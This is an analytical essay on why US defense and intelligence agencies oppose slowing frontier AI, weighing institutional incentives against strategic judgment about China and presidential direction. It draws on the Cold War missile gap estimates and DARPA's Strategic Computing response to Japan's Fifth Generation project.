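# Why defense and intelligence agencies favor faster AI: institutional incentives and strategic judgment about China

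## The competing explanations and how to tell them apart

US defense and intelligence agencies are among the strongest supporters of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They use AI systems and pay for AI weapons, and their leaders have mostly opposed proposals to slow the private laboratories that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The main agencies are the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the military services within it, and intelligence organizations such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA).

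Security officials mostly spoke against slowing down when the question came up in 2026. This is puzzling because their agencies exist to guard the country against danger, and some of the people who build frontier AI say openly that it is dangerous. One might expect officials with that job to favor restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing, pausing or capping of frontier AI development, or at least to be divided about it.

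Critics attribute the agencies' support for faster AI to institutional incentives, the rewards and penalties (money, mission, promotion, later jobs, blame) that come with an official's post whatever the threat is. Officials say that China is building the same technology and that the United States must not come second. If that is their real reason, they are acting on strategic judgment, a belief about China and AI that they base on evidence and would revise if the evidence changed. A less discussed possibility is political direction, where officials say what the president's policy requires. All three could be true of the same official at once, so the useful question is how much each one explains.

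### Using AI, funding it and refusing to slow it

Arguments about "the Pentagon and AI" tend to conflate three positions that officials can hold separately: support for agencies adopting existing models, support for publicly funding AI weapons such as autonomous drones, and opposition to restraints on what private laboratories may build next.

The fact that an agency is buying AI is weak evidence of why its leaders oppose restraint. An intelligence agency could want a model that translates foreign documents and be content with the models already on the market. A military service could want thousands of autonomous drones and lose nothing if the laboratories paused, since many of those drones need only small specialized programs. Officials could also oppose any pause while their own organization barely uses AI. An agency could even want both adoption and restraint, because a country that leads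 in a technology may gain from a cap that holds everyone where they are, provided it can check that the others comply.

Evidence for the strategic explanation needs the same care. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) traced how the US government has tried to control the private firms behind autonomous weapons. They conclude that geopolitical competition and technological change explain the shifts in policy better than domestic politics does. This supports strategy as a cause, but they are explaining how the government controls firms, and their theory does not predict a hands-off attitude. Fast-moving technology gives a government that depends on private expertise a reason to leave firms alone, but a strong rival gives it a reason to tighten control, since firms may build the wrong things or let the technology spread abroad. Where both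 pressures are intense, Johansen and Kruck expect "hard regulation", with binding rules, oversight bodies and penalties.

An official can therefore see China as a rival without opposing limits on frontier AI. To oppose limits because of that rivalry, the official must also believe that frontier AI will soon matter militarily, that slowing American laboratories would let China catch up, and that no agreement to slow down together could be verified. Each of these beliefs can be tested against evidence, so it is possible to check whether officials hold them as judgments.

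### Bureaucratic politics and the budget

The idea that officials' jobs shape their opinions about national security dates to research on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The political scientist Graham Allison argued that most accounts of foreign policy treat a government as one person weighing options. He proposed looking instead at the officials inside it, who see a problem differently depending on their positions and bargain over the outcome. The best-known maxim of this approach is "where you stand depends on where you sit." Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, developed the approach in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972).

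The head of a department needs the loyalty of the staff and earns it partly by defending their mission. The head's daily papers and meetings also concern the department's problems more than anyone else's. In bargaining, officials who admit doubt tend to lose to those who are sure. Allison's example was a quarrel in the late 1940s over the B-36 bomber, which competed with the Navy for money. Admiral Radford called the aircraft a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, said it could destroy distant targets that ground armies might need years to reach. Both men had the same adversary in mind, and their disagreement can be explained without assuming that either was lying.

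Allison also described organizations as driven by what they try to avoid. For the Air Force, this included a budget that grew by less than usual, a falling share of military spending, and another service encroaching on its missions. Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4 percent but reduced its share of the total, and the service protested loudly. The reaction puzzled officials in the defense secretary's office, but it makes sense if a service watches its share of spending as closely as the amount it receives.

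Allison thought an official's position reliably predicts their opinions for large classes of issues, and his examples were budgets and procurement. A proposal to pause training at a private laboratory is neither, so his claim may not apply to it. Bendor and Hammond (1992) also examined the theory's internal logic in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that his models "require substantial reformulation".

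William Niskanen, an economist who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, gave a more exact version of the money argument. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that officials try to maximize their bureau's total budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power, patronage and the ability to change things all rise with the budget, so even an official who only wants to do good will want a larger one.

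Niskanen's result depends mostly on his second assumption, that a bureau offers the legislature a whole program for a whole budget, to accept or reject, whereas a firm sells its product unit by unit. The legislature will accept as long as the program is worth its total cost, so the bureau can expand well past the point where the last unit is worth its cost. In his numerical example, the value of an extra unit is 200 − Q, where Q is the number of units already produced, and the bureau's cost for an extra unit is 75 + 0.5Q. The total value is therefore 200Q − Q²/2 and the total cost is 75Q + Q²/4. The bureau produces about 167 units, where the two totals are equal, while a competitive industry under the same conditions would produce 100. The bureau's last unit is worth about 33 and costs about 158. Compared with the competitive industry, the public's net gain falls from 5,000 to nothing, and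 the suppliers' surplus rises from 1,250 to about 3,470.

That last figure explains why suppliers, here defense contractors, are natural allies of a growing bureau. Niskanen expected bureaus to put considerable effort into raising demand for what they produce, with their suppliers' support. One technique he named was citing a military "requirement" that the country must meet regardless of cost.

The model is rough, and Niskanen said it would be difficult to test on the Department of Defense because no private firm makes the same product. A review of his collected work, *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, points out that in the 1971 book version he also assumed a legislature that accepts or rejects budgets without monitoring them carefully. Congress often monitors them more closely.

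Budget maximization gives strong reason to expect defense officials to support AI weapons, but weaker reason to expect them to oppose a slowdown in AI development. Laboratories' spending on frontier models is mostly private and never passes through the Pentagon's budget, so a pause would not directly take money from any official. It could still threaten military funding indirectly, because a race with China is a good reason for Congress to pay for AI weapons, and an agreement to slow down would make the race look less urgent.

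### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, similarly define it as concern beyond what a "disinterested analysis" would justify. They sort explanations for threat inflation into four groups, which differ on where the exaggeration starts.

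Domestic-political explanations start with incentives such as elections, budgets and personal advancement. Psychological explanations start with errors in how people process information. For example, people attribute a rival's arms purchases to hostile character but their own to circumstances. Constructivist explanations, which stress shared ideas and identity, start with what a society has taught its leaders to fear. Realists, who see states as seeking security in a world without a higher authority, mostly doubt that there is much threat inflation to explain. They argue that leaders plan for the worst case because they cannot know a rival's intentions, so estimates that look absurd twenty years later may have been reasonable at the time.

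The best defense of the security agencies is the realist reply that if nobody can say how close China is to a decisive AI capability, a cautious official may be right to act as though it were close. But nobody can say how likely a catastrophic AI accident is either, and an official who planned for the worst case on accidents would favor restraint. An official who plans for the worst case on China but the average case on accidents is following some rule other than worst-case planning, and the source of that rule needs explaining.

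A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors a smaller American military role abroad, explains threat inflation by who gains from military spending. High spending benefits a few organizations greatly but costs each taxpayer little, so those organizations have reason to study the subject and argue about it, while most taxpayers don't. The agencies also hold most of the information, because hardly anyone else can afford satellites. Officials can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out how probable it is.

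The theory's more useful prediction is about which threats an agency will exaggerate. Over time an agency builds its training, promotions and hierarchy around one way of working, called its doctrine. Its leaders will stress threats that call for more of that work, and will be slow to stress threats that require a different kind of organization, because that would put other people in charge. The Cato Institute's example is the Coast Guard, which might hesitate to stress the threat of terrorism if counterterrorism pulled it away from patrolling harbors.

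China fits American military doctrine well because it is a large state with ships, aircraft and missiles. An accident with a frontier model involves no enemy and would not obviously call for more of anything the Army, Navy or Air Force provides. The institutional-incentives theory therefore predicts that agencies will warn more loudly about Chinese AI than about accidents. But a sincere strategist who found the evidence about China stronger would do the same, so this pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

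Two considerations weaken the theory. First, the mission of intelligence agencies, particularly the CIA, is accuracy, so they have more reason than the military services' intelligence branches to assess threats correctly. The Cato Institute chapter acknowledges this but adds that the CIA may be persuaded by the services' analysts, may compromise to avoid isolation, and works for presidents who listen to the military. Second, rival agencies may correct each other. If the Army exaggerates an enemy threat to get more soldiers, the Air Force has a motive to dispute the claim to protect its own budget. This check should work best when one agency's gain is another's loss. It is probably weak for a claim such as "China is ahead in AI", which nearly every agency can use to justify a larger program.

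### Why militaries resist new technology

The incentives described so far all seem to encourage enthusiasm for faster AI. But other research has found that armed forces are often reluctant to accept new technology, which makes the incentive explanation harder to apply.

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) describes military organizations as seeking predictability and independence. New ways of fighting threaten both, so officers seldom adopt them unprompted. Civilian leaders who fear a rival tend to push for the change, as in Britain in the late 1930s, when civilians backed fighter defenses even though the Royal Air Force preferred bombers. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives civilians less credit. In his account, peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers create a new path to promotion, so that young officers who practice the new way of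 fighting can reach high rank, which can take a generation. One of his cases is American carrier aviation between the world wars.

If self-interest predicts both that officers will promote a technology and that they will resist it, the explanation can't be tested unless it also considers how the technology affects the existing hierarchy. Organizations tend to accept change that fits their doctrine, as the Cato Institute chapter also argues, and to resist change that upsets it. A program that helps a targeting officer work faster leaves the officer in place, but an autonomous aircraft that replaces pilots threatens the people who run an air force.

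The three positions on AI differ in what they require of an agency. Adoption can be painful, because someone has to give up a job, a budget line or a familiar procedure. More funding is welcome as long as it comes on top of existing programs. Opposing restraint requires almost no sacrifice, since the rules would fall on private companies. If institutional incentives explain these positions, officials should speak urgently about the race while their own organizations change slowly. People who believed that frontier AI would decide the next war ought to be willing to reorganize for it, even at the expense of their own branch. Posen's account adds that the source of the pressure matters. Civilians who force AI on unwilling services may well be responding to a rival or to the president, and the services' desire for bigger budgets would not explain the civilians' behavior well.

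### The blame threshold

Blame works differently from money, and fear of it can distort warnings even when every official is honest. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, notes that officials can face much worse consequences for devoting too few resources to a threat than for devoting too many. In the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worked hard at counterterrorism partly to avoid blame if another attack came.

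A small calculation shows the effect. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an official thinks a threat is real with probability p and must decide whether to warn. A false alarm costs C_over. A missed threat costs C_miss. Correct calls cost nothing. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × C_over, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

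p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

Suppose a false alarm gives an official a loss of 1 and a missed threat a loss of 10, because careers usually survive an excess of caution. Warning is then better for the official whenever the probability of the threat is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. False alarms hurt the public more, through taxes and unnecessary policies, so suppose its losses are 5 and 10. Its threshold is 5/15, or about 33 percent. If the official honestly puts the probability at 20 percent, the official's expected loss is 2 from silence and 0.8 from warning, so the official warns. The public's expected loss is 2 from silence and 4 from the warning. At any probability between about 9 and 33 percent, an honest official will give warnings that leave the public worse off on average.

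The harm would be small if the official said "20 percent" and left the decision to others, but warnings in public debate often omit the probability. The calculation also doesn't explain warnings about likely threats. Above 33 percent, the official and the public want the same thing, so blame isn't needed to explain why an official would give the warning if they believe that China will probably take the lead unless America hurries.

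Nobody has measured how the penalties for underestimating and overestimating a threat compare, and the ratio is not fixed. Rosenberg gives a counterexample from the 2012 presidential debates, when Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat. The overestimate hurt Romney, largely because it seemed to imply that he underestimated terrorism. When the penalty for a false alarm rises, so does the threshold for raising an alarm.

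If China gained a decisive advantage through AI, Congress would ask the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies why they had not seen it coming. If a private company's model caused a catastrophe, the first questions would go to the company and the next ones probably to civilian regulators. No military service or intelligence agency was set up to prevent accidents at private laboratories. In the same illustration, an official's personal penalty for missing an accident might therefore be 1 instead of 10, with the penalty for a false alarm still 1. An official who was equally honest about both dangers would then warn of a Chinese lead at a probability of 9 percent, but of an accident only at 50 percent.

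That asymmetry can be tested. If a law made an agency answerable for AI accidents, or if an accident happened in the agency's own systems, the agency would face worse consequences for missing one. Its officials should then warn about accidents more, even without new evidence about how likely they are.

### Sincere beliefs with institutional causes

Much of the public argument is about whether officials mean what they say. Rosenberg distinguishes knowingly exaggerating a threat from honestly emphasizing one that the speaker believes is massive, and admits that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. The distinction matters less than it seems to when weighing the explanations, because institutions can lead officials to sincerely believe in the threat.

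Institutional interests can shape sincere beliefs through selection. People who choose careers in defense are more likely than others to think that military power works and that there are threats to use it against. Those who are good at the organization's main task then get promoted, and they rarely doubt its value. Socialization is a second route. Officials learn to value the mission through years of training, briefings and contact with colleagues, and new political leaders from outside learn to talk the same way. The third route is psychological. As Thrall and Cramer explain, people tend to protect their self-image and justify their past decisions, so leaders who look self-serving to outsiders may sincerely believe that they serve the nation.

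An official who passes through all this may sincerely believe what they say about China. The belief can still depend on the institution, in the sense that the official would have drawn a different conclusion from the same facts after a different career. Under the definition given earlier, the belief is a strategic judgment only if the official would revise it if the evidence changed, and sincerity does not establish that they would.

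A belief with an institutional cause can still be true. Air Force officers have career reasons to think aircraft are important, and they are right. But if institutional incentives produced an official's belief, the fact that the official holds it is no longer a reason to trust it. Judging whether China is close behind or ahead still requires evidence about China.

### Political direction

The strongest early objection to the bureaucratic politics explanation was that it left out the president. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, pointed out that the president chooses the heads of the large agencies, decides who gets a hearing, and influences the agencies' budgets and missions. Agency heads share the president's values to begin with, and the president dismisses those who keep disagreeing. An agency needs the president's continued support to pursue its own interests successfully.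 Krasner accepted that bureaucracies sometimes decide policy by themselves, but mainly on matters the president ignores.

He also listed officials whose views did not follow from the offices they held. During the missile crisis, the secretary of defense favored a much more peaceful approach than the military did. In 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy over Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. Two of the most influential advisers in the missile crisis, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president and had no bureaucratic interests to protect.

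Political direction is easy to mistake for either of the other explanations. If a president decides that America must win an AI race, agency heads will publicly agree and give strategic reasons, as presidents do for such policies. Their budgets may rise at the same time, which looks like self-interest. If political direction is the cause, statements should change across many agencies at once, soon after the president's policy changes, even among officials whose agencies gain nothing. Former officials, and civil servants speaking in private, should be freer to disagree.

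Krasner also worried that the bureaucratic explanation excuses elected leaders. If the push for faster AI comes from "the machine," nobody in particular has chosen it. The political-direction explanation attributes the choice to the president but doesn't explain why the president made it. The reason may again be a judgment about China, or the advice of agencies and firms with something to gain.

### Four tests

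The explanations predict different behavior in at least four respects.

| Test | Institutional incentives | Strategic judgment | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the position follow the office's stake when officials share the same evidence? | Yes, offices with more to gain take stronger positions | No, officials with the same evidence mostly converge | No, appointees agree whatever their office |
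| Does the position move when the evidence moves? | Slowly or not at all | Yes, in either direction | It moves with the president's policy |
| Do officials hold the position at a cost to their office? | Rarely | Sometimes | When the president wants it |
| Do informed people without a stake agree? | Not reliably | Mostly | Not reliably |

Comparing offices works only if they have seen the same evidence. Because of secrecy, an Air Force analyst and a State Department analyst may have read different reports. The clearest cases are joint estimates in which several agencies examined the same intelligence and recorded their disagreements, as they did over the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. Agreement is also ambiguous when every office has a similar stake, as is roughly the case with AI funding.

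The most direct test of strategic judgment is whether a position changes with the evidence, because being open to revision is part of what the term means. Officials who pass this test would become calmer at signs of Chinese weakness as well as more alarmed at signs of Chinese progress. Failing it does not prove self-interest, since people generally cling to their beliefs even when no budget is at stake, and a cautious planner may reasonably wait for more than one piece of good news. The Cato Institute chapter suggests also checking whether agencies talk about a threat more when it declines, since organizations that depend on the threat may do so.

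Sacrifices are the hardest evidence to fake. An official who gives up money, authority or a favored program for a view probably doesn't hold that view to gain those things. But the sacrifice may still please a superior. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put President Kennedy's budget concerns ahead of the Air Force's wish for the Skybolt missile, he acted against the interests of a service he oversaw but served those of the president who had appointed him. Krasner used the episode as evidence of presidential influence, and the same caution applies to any AI official who makes a sacrifice that the White House wanted.

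Few people in this field are both informed and without a stake. Think-tank analysts often depend on Pentagon contracts or hope for a government post. Some retired officers go through the "revolving door" to work for firms that sell to their former colleagues. AI lab executives know the technology best and have the largest stakes. University researchers are freer, but they cannot see the classified intelligence, so officials can always reply that the researchers would agree if they had. That reply is sometimes true, and it carries more weight when the intelligence later becomes public and supports it.

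## The missile gap and Japan's computer project: two earlier technology scares

The "missile gap" is a rare case in which outsiders can check how fairly security officials judged a rival. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. Satellites later showed how few the Soviets had, and the government has since declassified the papers containing each agency's estimate. In the 1980s, a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers caused a scare about AI itself. The Pentagon responded with its own program, which it let lapse after ten years.

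Both cases were about funding, so they show how agencies treat evidence of a foreign threat when money depends on it. They are weaker evidence about why officials oppose restraint, because nobody in 1960 or 1983 was asking the government to slow a private laboratory.

### Counting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and soon after, the Soviet Union put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. In a special estimate that December, American analysts wrote that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might already be running on a "crash" basis. According to a CIA history (1975), the missile gap controversy began with that estimate and was prolonged by a lack of information that lasted until late 1961.

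The Soviets had already fooled American analysts once, at an air display in 1955. The same ten heavy bombers seem to have flown past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the "bomber gap" to this display.

The dispute over missiles took place in National Intelligence Estimates. The director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, submitted these joint papers, and the other agencies either accepted them or dissented in footnotes. The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers each agency expected to be operational in mid-1961, except for the last column, which gives September estimates of the force that already existed.

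| Agency | February 1960 | August and December 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 140–200 | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | at least 120 | about 50 |
| Army | about 140 | 50 | a few | 10–25 |
| Navy | about 140 | 50 | a few | 10–25 |
| State Department | near the top of 140–200 | near the top of 150–200 | 75–125 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |

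The February 1960 figures come from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. That paper gives a joint range of 140–200 and no separate CIA number. The August figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and the CIA (1960) repeated them in December. The June 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual number is the one usually given in later histories, which place the missiles at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

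### How the estimates followed the money

The Air Force flew the long-range bombers and was building the land-based missiles, so it had the most to gain from high estimates of the Soviet force. Its own estimates were at or near the top every time. The Army and the Navy competed with it for the same budget, and until September 1961 they gave the lowest numbers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* concludes that the services' positions reflected their conviction that the estimates would affect their shares of defense spending. John and Joan Bird, both retired CIA analysts, wrote it for their old agency. The CIA had a stake too. Government directives had reserved military intelligence for the services, and the CIA won a wider role partly by correcting their numbers.

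How the agencies revised their estimates is more revealing than how those estimates ranked. In early 1960 the estimates were fairly close, and all the agencies thought more than 200 launchers unlikely. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* records that an "exhaustive re-examination" of the evidence then positively identified no operational launch site apart from the test range. Afterward, the Army and Navy cut their estimate from about 140 to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200.

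The Army's intelligence chief treated the failure to find launch sites as evidence that few existed. He reasoned that an ICBM site took 18 to 28 months to build, so if the Air Force were right, more than 450 launching facilities should already have been under construction or complete. The CIA's smaller estimate would have required at least 150 under construction in early 1960. He didn't think American intelligence could have missed so much construction. His colleagues had dismissed the failure to find sites as insufficient evidence, and he warned that dismissing it led to "unrealistic overestimation".

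The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for a force that merely deterred attack, so he expected them to build missiles as fast as they could. He also interpreted the fragmentary evidence differently. In December 1960 the joint estimate listed three possible ICBM launch areas, while he claimed to have identified more than 20 areas for ICBMs and medium-range missiles together.

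The estimates differed more for later years. In August 1960 the Air Force projected 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Because missiles take years to build, the forecasts for 1963 mattered more to the budget than the count for 1960, and there was less evidence to constrain them.

Budget interests do not explain everything in the table. The State Department bought no missiles, yet in 1960 its estimate was close to the Air Force's. Its intelligence director thought Soviet planners would want a large force quickly, to threaten American bases before the United States could protect its own missiles. The intelligence director of the Joint Staff, which serves all the military chiefs, also favored a high number and called the Army and Navy projection "invalid and unwarranted for inclusion in this document".

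It is also not obvious that low estimates of the Soviet missile force served the Army and Navy. The Army wanted money for Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Navy was building Polaris submarines, whose selling point was that a surprise missile attack could not destroy them at sea. A large Soviet force would have strengthened the case for both programs, so a critic could have attributed high estimates to self-interest too. The budget explanation works only if the Army and Navy cared more about losing money to the Air Force than about gaining it for their own systems. That may well be true, but the estimates alone do not prove it.

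### Why high estimates were defensible for a time

Soviet leaders worked hard to seem stronger than they were. In February 1959, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. As Bird and Bird document, a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no agent with access to the missile program. The Soviet missile tests were real and mostly successful, which made the boast easier to believe.

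The Soviet Union also had the capacity to build the missiles. Analysts calculated in the June 1961 estimate that one large factory working efficiently could have produced 200 to 300 ICBMs by then. They could not know that the Soviet leaders had chosen to wait. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, used fuel that could not be stored in the missile, and depended on railway lines. By September the agencies had concluded that Moscow had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles while it developed a better one.

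An underestimate could have been disastrous. Most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at a limited number of air bases, and protected missile sites would not be ready in quantity until after 1961. In February 1960 the agencies calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could almost certainly damage those bases severely. They doubted that the Soviets would attempt such a buildup, since it would take a crash program and American forces could still retaliate. The Air Force thought Soviet missiles were more accurate and reliable than the other agencies did, so it considered even 185 launchers a grave danger. A cautious planner whose budget was not at stake could have taken that possibility seriously.

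The CIA and President Dwight Eisenhower resisted the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. Eisenhower refused to raise spending to emergency levels, although Democrats, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, accused him of letting the country fall behind. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he called the bomber gap a fiction and told Congress that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same".

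The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, dated May 1961, show that it too had cut its figure for mid-1961, from 150 to between 50 and 100, mainly because the Soviet program seemed to be proceeding at a moderate pace. Its analysts admitted that a strict reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50. The CIA deserves credit for revising early, but its new figure was still far too high.

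### What the photographs settled

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the Soviet ICBM test range in August 1957. Its pictures showed that the missile existed and what its launch pad looked like, but they did not cover most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed it. Eisenhower also stopped the flights over Soviet territory for 16 months in the middle of the controversy, partly in response to Soviet protests. The flights ended for good after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

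One photograph could show that a missile site existed, but showing that there were few sites required pictures of nearly every plausible location. The CORONA satellites made such coverage possible. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. But coverage built up slowly, and in December the agencies still repeated their August estimates. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working missiles.

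Analysts could still disagree about what the pictures showed. In June 1961 the Air Force saw reasonably good evidence of 10 to 15 operational missile complexes. The CIA saw such evidence for two to four, and the Army and Navy doubted even those. Over the next three months, analysts identified three complexes for certain in satellite photographs, all still under construction. The launch pads matched a new type at the test range that the agencies believed the Soviets had designed for their next missile, so the sites added almost nothing to current strength. The agencies estimated that they now had good coverage of more than half the territory where deployment was most likely, and they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

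The Air Force also cut its estimate, from at least 120 to about 50, but it alone rejected the new range. One reason it gave was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was aggressive during that year's Berlin crisis, but a leader who is bluffing also acts strong, so his behavior could not show whether his force was large or small.

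The new photographs lowered some estimates, but the agencies kept their figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, and said they were now more confident in it. They had been roughly right about that threat throughout.

### Spending after the gap disappeared

The launches of 1957 had led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. In the spring of 1961, before the decisive estimate, Kennedy accelerated Polaris and Minuteman, the Air Force's new solid-fuel missile, and he did not reverse that decision after the estimate. Over the rest of the decade the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

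Air Force leaders had wanted several times as many Minutemen. In an often-repeated account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that 1,000 was the smallest number Congress would accept. If so, belief in the missile gap still influenced the budget after intelligence had refuted it, because politicians who had promised to close the gap could not easily abandon that promise. This institutional momentum came from Congress and the White House as much as from the Air Force.

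Some of the spending had another justification. The Soviet Union built a large missile force later in the 1960s, and around 1970 it overtook the United States in the number of ICBMs. American estimates during that buildup tended to be too low. It was reasonable for an official in 1962 to defend Minuteman as insurance against a future buildup, even though the program had won support through the false claim that America was already behind.

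### The missile gap and the four tests

The evidence that positions follow an office's stake is good but incomplete. In late 1960 the Air Force's missile estimate was about 196 too high. All the agencies shared roughly 46 of that error, since the lowest estimate was 50, and the Air Force added the other 150. It would be wrong to attribute all 150 to its budget, because the State Department made nearly the same mistake with no such budget at stake.

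The agencies' responses to new evidence better distinguish institutional incentives from strategic judgment. The State Department lowered its figure in June 1961 and accepted the joint estimate in September. The Air Force raised its figure when searches found nothing, and after photographs persuaded everyone else, it kept a number at least twice as high as theirs. A sincere belief about Soviet aims can explain why the Air Force started high, but strategic judgment alone is a weaker explanation for why the agency with the most at stake held out longest.

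Few participants clearly gave up anything by holding their view. The Army's low estimate of Soviet missiles weakened the case for its own Nike-Zeus anti-missile system, but it also weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget. Eisenhower's sacrifice was clearer, since his refusal to spend more hurt his party and he could not publish the secret evidence that supported him. We can hardly test whether disinterested people agreed, because outsiders saw only speeches and leaks.

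Pressure from political leaders explains little about the estimates. The Air Force openly disagreed with President Eisenhower, who wanted to spend less. The intelligence agencies concluded under Kennedy that the missile gap did not exist, even though he had campaigned on it.

The comparison with AI fails in two important ways. First, missiles can be counted, but nobody can photograph how capable a country's AI will be in two years, though outsiders can test many Chinese models directly and could not inspect Soviet missiles. Second, claims about Chinese AI mostly lack a check that the Air Force's missile numbers faced. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to attack its numbers, and their dissents reached the president in the same document.

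### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, understand speech and translate languages. Work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo. Its researchers relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine deduces the answers. They planned to build special computers that would run many deductions at once.

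The announcement alarmed American computer scientists because Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in cars and consumer electronics. In their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that computing might be next. Feigenbaum, who worked at Stanford, was a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He knew the subject well, but he also had a financial interest in it because he had helped found companies that sold these programs.

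That year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started the Strategic Computing program. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how two officials with different aims shaped the program. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for a large increase in funding. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would not pay for general research and insisted on military applications. Cooper also used the Japanese project to frighten members of Congress, and later said so openly.

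In Roland and Shiman's account, Kahn wanted the program because he thought the technology was ready. The threat from Japan was not his original reason, but it made Congress easier to persuade to fund the program. This is close to Niskanen's picture of a bureau that works to raise demand for what it produces. Kahn may still have been right about the technology, and many people sincerely worried about Japan.

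### What Strategic Computing promised and delivered

Each of the three original applications was intended for a different military service. DARPA promised the Army an autonomous land vehicle that could find its way across country. It promised the Air Force a "pilot's associate", a set of expert systems that would monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest plans to a fighter pilot. The Navy would get a battle management system to help commanders track forces and compare options. This gave all three services a reason to support a research program they had not requested.

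DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years and spent roughly $1 billion over the decade. It aimed to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that progress in each would make the applications possible.

Researchers improved speech recognition and computer vision, and DARPA's support helped bring parallel computers to market, but the applications did less well. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, the land vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at roughly walking pace. It later went faster and avoided some obstacles, but it had trouble with changes in light and shadow and was never close to being useful to the Army. The pilot's associate was largely confined to simulators. The Navy tried out planning software at its Pacific headquarters, but the software was far from being able to manage a battle. Roland and Shiman's main criticism is that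 the separate advances never combined into the general machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

### Why the program ended

The program's founders, Cooper and Kahn, both left DARPA in 1985, and a deficit law passed that December put pressure on the budget. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over the computing office. He doubted that expert systems would lead to real intelligence, cut much of the AI work, and soon ended support for the land vehicle. The commercial market for expert systems was failing at about the same time.

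By the early 1990s DARPA had moved its effort to high-performance computing, which promised faster machines for scientific problems and did not depend on progress in artificial intelligence. Strategic Computing disappeared from the budget in 1993, and no one formally announced that it had failed. The Japanese project had finished its main phase in 1992. Its researchers had built working parallel machines, but ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted specialized ones.

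The way Strategic Computing ended shows a limit of the institutional explanation. An official at DARPA looked at poor results and cut the work. If agencies simply protected their programs, DARPA would have kept defending this one and found new reasons to fear Japan. The official made the cuts several years before the Japanese project ended, so the evidence that changed DARPA's policy was mostly about American technology.

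Still, DARPA was more willing to give up a purpose than money, and computing research remained one of its main activities under a new name and justification. DARPA's programs are also unusually easy to stop, because its managers typically leave after a few years and it has no large corps of officers whose promotions depend on one kind of weapon. Programs are probably much harder to stop where careers last longer than projects, as in the Air Force of 1960, which had built its whole hierarchy around long-range bombing.

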